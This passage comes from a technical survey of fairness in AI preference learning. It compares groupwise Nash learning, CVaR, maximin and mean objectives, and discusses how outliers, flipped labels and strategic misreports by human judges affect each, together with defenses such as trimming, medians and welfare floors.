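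With enough data, no fixed lottery would beat the resulting policy by much in a vote among any group's members, so the distortion bound for Nash learning carries over to each group. Adding more groups barely increases the data the method needs, but small groups increase it a lot. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of judges takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for a group that makes up 10%. The guarantee covers each listed group's average, so parents and experts could both do well while parents who are experts do badly.

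Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They used six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group, relative to the best single lottery for that group.

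| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without separate groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of the utility its best lottery would have given it, while 1.08 means about 93%. The same algorithm without separate groups did almost as badly as Nash learning, which suggests that the improvement came from treating groups differently.

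Serving the coffees at random was better for the worst-served group than either method that gave everyone the same trained lottery. Both methods raised average utility but left several groups worse off than random service did. The possible gains and losses were small because training limited how far a policy could depart from random service, so no policy could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

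The size of the improvement depends partly on how Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups. They used a reserved tenth of the ratings to help find groups, including some whose preferences differed from the average, and they had already seen the coffee data. Distinctive groups gain most from separate treatment, so arbitrary groups would probably gain less. Distortion measures only how far a group falls short of its own best lottery, so a group that dislikes all four coffees could still have a distortion of 1.

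### When one policy has to serve everyone

The coffee ratings are the only preferences in these experiments that came from people, and they don't concern language models. In the other tests of group methods, researchers wrote the preferences as prompts or scoring formulas and checked whether an algorithm could satisfy them. This is a reasonable test of an algorithm, but it provides little evidence about fairness because the researchers had already decided who the groups were. The scores also measure how well the replies suited a group, rather than how well off its members were.

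Most of the tested preferences don't require a compromise either, because users who want short, friendly or advanced explanations can ask for them. Separate replies would also help the college assistant's students. If the assistant knows which students need the grant information, it can give it only to them, which raises the average gain from 1.2 to 2. Every student then gets the better of the two replies, so there is no loss to divide among them and the choice of baseline for CVaR no longer matters.

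If the assistant has to guess which group each student belongs to, and is right 90% of the time in each group, the average gain is still about 1.7, but 2% of all students need the information and don't get it. They are likely to be the low-income students whose profiles look least typical of their group. The group's average would hide their loss, but the assistant can prevent it by asking students instead of guessing.

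A shared policy is unavoidable when many people receive the same output. Chakraborty and colleagues include a simple simulation of a publicly funded vehicle that delivers goods to two groups. The vehicle can take only one route at a time, so somebody has to decide how to balance the groups' interests. The same decision arises when an assistant drafts a public notice or a summary for a divided committee.

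A developer may also need one policy because group membership is unknown or because users don't want the assistant to rely on it. Even knowing a user's group may not help. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case distortion bound for a single shared lottery.

Separate replies also can't resolve conflicts with people outside the conversation. If some users want help harassing someone, giving them the replies they prefer would reduce their group's distortion. The victim's loss would not affect any group's score unless the victim was also in the data. The developer needs one rule for such requests, whoever makes them, and has to count the victims as stakeholders when choosing it.

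## Outliers, errors and strategic reports in the tail

A tail objective makes the outcome depend on very few of the people a developer has decided to count. With 1,000 judges and q = 0.05, CVaR averages the fifty lowest utilities, so each of those fifty people has 20 times the weight they would have in an ordinary average, and everyone else has none. A critic might object that this gives a veto to whoever is in the tail, including people who are there by mistake or because they lied. Ten coordinated false reports could make up a fifth of the tail.

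Suppose utilities run from 0 to 10. Policy E gives everybody 6, while policy F gives ten people 7 and everybody else 5. The mean, CVaR and maximin all rank E first. The ten people who would gain from F report 0 for E and 10 for F instead of their true utilities. The last column shows how many such reports it takes to put F first.

| Rule | E, true | F, true | E, reported | F, reported | False reports needed |
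|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.02 | 5.94 | 5.05 | 91 |
| CVaR at q = 0.05 | 6 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Maximin | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The mean is robust here because the scale is bounded. If people could report any number, a single report of −1,000 for E would change which option is selected by the mean, and −45 would be enough to change which is selected by CVaR.

Small samples, labelling errors and implausible hypotheses can also put bad numbers in the tail, even when no one lies. Some of these problems are easier to fix for reward hypotheses than for people.

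### Small samples

In BROIL's factory test, a 1% tail contained only 20 of the 2,000 sampled reward functions. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) analyzes the usual estimate of CVaR, which starts from the estimated value at risk and adjusts it by the total shortfall in the tail divided by nq, where n is the number of observations and q is the tail fraction. An error in that total therefore matters more when q is small.

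If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of CVaR is about 2.5 times that of the mean at q = 0.05 and 4.6 times at q = 0.01. Estimating CVaR at q = 0.01 as precisely as the mean therefore takes about 21 times as many observations. Heavier tails usually make this worse. One version of the estimator ignores observations beyond a cutoff, which limits the effect of any single extreme value.

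For reward hypotheses, a computer can often draw more samples from the posterior, which makes the estimate more precise but can't correct a wrong posterior. Finding more people from a small group is harder. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers a developer who can collect only a limited amount of feedback, and finds that suitable welfare weights can give chosen subgroups priority. With enough aversion to inequality, the weighted and unweighted objectives lead to the same max-min allocation.

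### Outliers and trimming

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* how outliers affect CVaR when the cases are training examples. They trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend. CVaR training gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group. CVaR training became stable after they removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, those that an ordinary model fitted worst. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, its performance fell sharply, while ordinary training barely changed.

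Their remedy is to ignore a small share of cases, the worst ones, and apply CVaR to the rest. *Contextures* (2025) describes this as putting the weight on the second-worst fraction of the samples. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group on COMPAS and two larger datasets: CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs, and CivilComments, where it is to recognize toxic comments.

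| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Without trimming, CVaR clearly helped the worst-off group only on CelebA, where it also lowered average accuracy from 95% to 83%. Trimming improved on CVaR on all three datasets. But Zhai and colleagues selected the best models and settings using validation data with group labels, and a developer who uses CVaR because they lack such labels could not do the same.

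The best amount of trimming is also hard to know in advance. On CelebA with q = 0.2, accuracy for the worst-off group peaked when the method ignored 0.5% of cases, then fell as it ignored more. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that dataset, so a 1% trim could remove the whole group. In theory, setting q to the smallest group's share is enough to protect it, but the best value of q with trimming was 0.25, about thirty times that share.

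Ignoring the lowest 1% of reports would defeat the attack on policy E, because it would remove the ten zeros and return E's CVaR to 6. But if ten people really would get 0 under E, the same trim would exclude the people the tail objective was supposed to protect. The reports are identical in the two cases, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Implausible hypotheses and self-interested people

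CVaR limits an implausible reward hypothesis's influence according to its credence, but maximin does not. When the hypotheses are sampled, the maximin result also depends on the sample size. If samples are independent, a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million has about a 0.2% chance of appearing among 2,000 samples, but a 63% chance among a million. Drawing more samples to improve accuracy therefore makes an absurd hypothesis more likely to determine the maximin result. Under CVaR at q = 0.01, one absurd sample among 2,000 makes up a twentieth of the tail, which is far more than its credence justifies, but its share shrinks as the sample grows.

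This protection doesn't carry over fully to people, because they can put themselves in the tail by what they report. Anyone who expects the rule to favour those with low utilities has a reason to report a low utility under the policies they dislike. Reward hypotheses don't create this problem, because the robot calculates each hypothesis's return from the policy, and that return is the same whether the designer then takes the mean or the minimum.

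The match between risk measures and welfare functions holds only when the numbers in the table are fixed. If people supply the numbers, changing the rule can change what they report, so the developer may apply the new rule to a different table.

Alice could also mislead her robot about what she wants, but this would usually harm her, since the robot acts for her. She loses this protection if other people supply the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues suggest that BROIL could use credences from a method that tolerates a few bad demonstrations. Giving less weight to a suspicious demonstration is not unfair to any hypothesis, but doing the same with a stakeholder's report may wrong that person.

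### How corruption depends on the tail fraction

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an adversary who sees each comparison label and may flip it. The system performs K runs and receives one comparison for each, and the adversary can flip at most C of the K labels. They measure *regret*, here the total shortfall from the best achievable CVaR over all the runs. With known dynamics, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, their upper bound is

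(d/κ) · √(K/q) + dC/(κq)

where d is the number of reward features and κ reflects how much a comparison reveals about the underlying rewards. The first term comes from ordinary uncertainty and the second from flipped labels. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.05 multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

The difference comes from the dual form of CVaR, where a single case's weight can rise to 1/q but the average weight stays at 1. Ordinary errors fall on cases with high and low weights alike, but an attacker can concentrate on the cases with the highest weights.

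With 6,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants, the second term exceeds the first after about 77 flipped labels at q = 1 and about 17 at q = 0.05. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that an attack would do this much damage. The tail here also consists of a policy's worst runs rather than its worst-off people. But the dependence on 1/q matches the earlier example, where ten false reports out of 1,000 made up a fifth of the tail.

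Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons about features on which the system still has little information, where a flipped label has the most influence. In a small simulation with 6,000 runs and 20 flipped labels, this reduced regret from about 5,400 to about 2,650 when the dynamics were known. A third method, which ignored the possibility of corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either, but its confidence sets became unreliable as the number of flipped labels increased. The main experiments all used q = 0.2, so they don't test how damage varies with q.

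### Strategic reports under other rules

Judges can manipulate maximin even when they only compare responses. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two judges and two responses.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second judge, true utility | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First judge, apparent utility after misreporting | 0 | 0.75 |

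With honest answers, MaxMin-RLHF picks a, whose lowest utility is 0.5. If the first judge answers as though a were worthless to her, the method picks b and she gains 0.25. If the method can randomize, it picks b 57% of the time, so she still gains on average. Comparisons alone don't reveal levels of utility, but this model assumes that each judge's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A judge who misrepresents her weights therefore also changes how high her utility appears to be.

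Maximizing average welfare can be just as vulnerable. Suppose ten judges each value one response at 1 and another at 0. An eleventh judge values the first at 0 and the second at 0.01, but reports 11 for the second. The second response now has the higher reported total, so it is chosen, and true total utility falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to show that one strategic judge can destroy almost all the welfare that an averaging method would have achieved.

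A developer could ignore stated strength and count only votes, but voting rules can be manipulated too. In the earlier Borda count example, 60% of judges ranked X above Y above Z, the rest ranked Y above Z above X, and Y won. If just over a third of the first group pretend to prefer Z to Y, X wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting feedback is partly a problem of *mechanism design*, in which the developer chooses incentives, sampling and aggregation rules that still work when participants try to influence the result. Someone who supplies responses can also influence the result without voting, because adding near-duplicates of a response can change the rewards of other responses, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

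A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. With k judges, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most 1/k of the best total welfare in the worst case. The proof uses voting theorems showing that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed judge, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose ten judges each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that judge and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. Following one judge gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives nearly 10.

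With extra assumptions, rules can do better. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each judge values each feature and take the median across judges, making a cautious allowance for estimation error. A judge who already values a feature above the median doesn't move the median by exaggerating that view. If policies can vary each feature independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks as the judges supply more comparisons.

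They also prove that this method approaches the best average welfare as judges and data increase, but the proof assumes that the median approaches the mean. That assumption holds for symmetric distributions but not for the college grant, where the median gain from mentioning the grant is −1 and the mean is 1.2, however many students take part. The method would therefore leave the grant out. It prevents the minority from exaggerating, but it also ignores how much they really have at stake.

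Wojtowicz and colleagues find a similar drawback in *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. The rule is strategyproof, but it can do great harm when a small group has a lot at stake and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. This pattern was uncommon in their four datasets of human choices, which include kidney allocation and preferences over chatbot replies, so the loss of welfare was limited. They also show that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if judges never make mistakes and the system later chooses between the same pairs of responses, with probabilities that match the votes. A system that always gives the highest-scoring response doesn't meet this condition, so the Borda example still applies to it.

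Repeated training may change the incentives. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select which outputs are used for training, and proves that neither can improve its long-run result by misreporting its preferences. This is encouraging, but the analysis covers only two parties, and the theorem does not address whether the result is fair.

### Replies to the veto objection

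One response is to limit each person's weight, as CVaR already does compared with maximin. The attack on E needs 9 false reports at q = 0.05 and 34 at q = 0.2. Giving the mean half the weight at q = 0.05 raises the number from 9 to 16. Limiting weight in these ways also weakens protection for small groups whose members really are badly off.

A developer can also average people's reports within larger groups. If all ten false reports come from one group of fifty, that group's average for E is 4.8, so maximin over groups picks F. In a group of a hundred, the average is 5.4 and the attack fails. But this defense works only if the attackers can't choose their group. MaxMin-RLHF sorts judges by their answers, so people who coordinate their answers could end up in a group of their own. A larger group's average can also hide a badly off person.

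Checking people's needs independently deals with the problem more directly than relying on their own reports. Hospital triage can give priority to the sickest because staff examine the patients, and the college assistant's developer could similarly check household income. But checking intrudes on people's privacy, and those in greatest need may be the least able to produce documents. It also suits some interests better than others, since income is fairly easy to check but distress at a chatbot's replies is not.

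Defenders of tail objectives can also argue that minorities need more than proportional influence. Under the mean, a group that makes up 1% of users has 1% of the weight and loses whenever the other 99% have slightly more at stake in total. Tail objectives are meant to give the badly off extra weight, so doing so is not by itself an objection to them. This is a good reply when the people in the tail really are badly off, but it doesn't justify rewarding false reports or giving extra weight to a sincere preference to harm someone else.

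The reply is also a better argument for giving the tail a large weight than for giving it a veto. Pure CVaR doesn't change when any of the 950 people above the tail lose, as long as they stay above it. With half the weight on the mean, their losses count, although one unit for a person in the tail still outweighs 20 units for a person above it. A developer who finds this ratio too high can choose a larger q or put more weight on the mean.

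Another way to limit this influence is to set a welfare floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set level, which is equivalent to giving extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below it. People stop getting priority once they reach the floor, whereas CVaR always favours the bottom 5%, however well off they are.

Researchers tested welfare floors on the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot replies. Maximizing average welfare left some people worse off than choosing replies at random would have, and floors could prevent this. Most of the loss in average welfare from adding floors came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet. Critics of giving people this kind of veto can point to that loss, and defenders can reply that maximizing the average would have harmed these people. Floors also depend on honest reports,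 since people can gain influence by exaggerating their losses.
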